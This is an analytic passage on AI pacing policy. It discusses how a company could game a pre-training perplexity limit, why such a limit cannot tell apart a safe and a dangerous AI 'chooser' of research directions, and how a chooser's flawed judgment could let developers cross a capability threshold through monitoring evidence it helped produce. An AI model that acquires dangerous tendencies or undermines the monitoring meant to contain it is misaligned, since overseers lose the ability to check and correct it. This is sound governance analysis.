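Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never writes the letter Z would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks. Larsen and colleagues still consider the limit harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, and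 they support it if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods under the limit. If it were later relaxed, a company could use those methods all at once and make a much larger step than anyone had tested.

A perplexity limit would not distinguish Chooser A from Chooser B, because developers could build both from the same base model, with the same perplexity, and B's dangerous tendency could come entirely from later training on outcomes. The limit also would not stop a dangerous biology experiment.

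A capability threshold could stop one important kind of research choice, a direction that leads to a much more capable model, regardless of the chooser's record or reasons. But developers could cross the threshold by showing that they can still monitor their models. If the same chooser had picked the research behind that evidence, an error in its judgment could let developers cross the threshold meant to contain that error.
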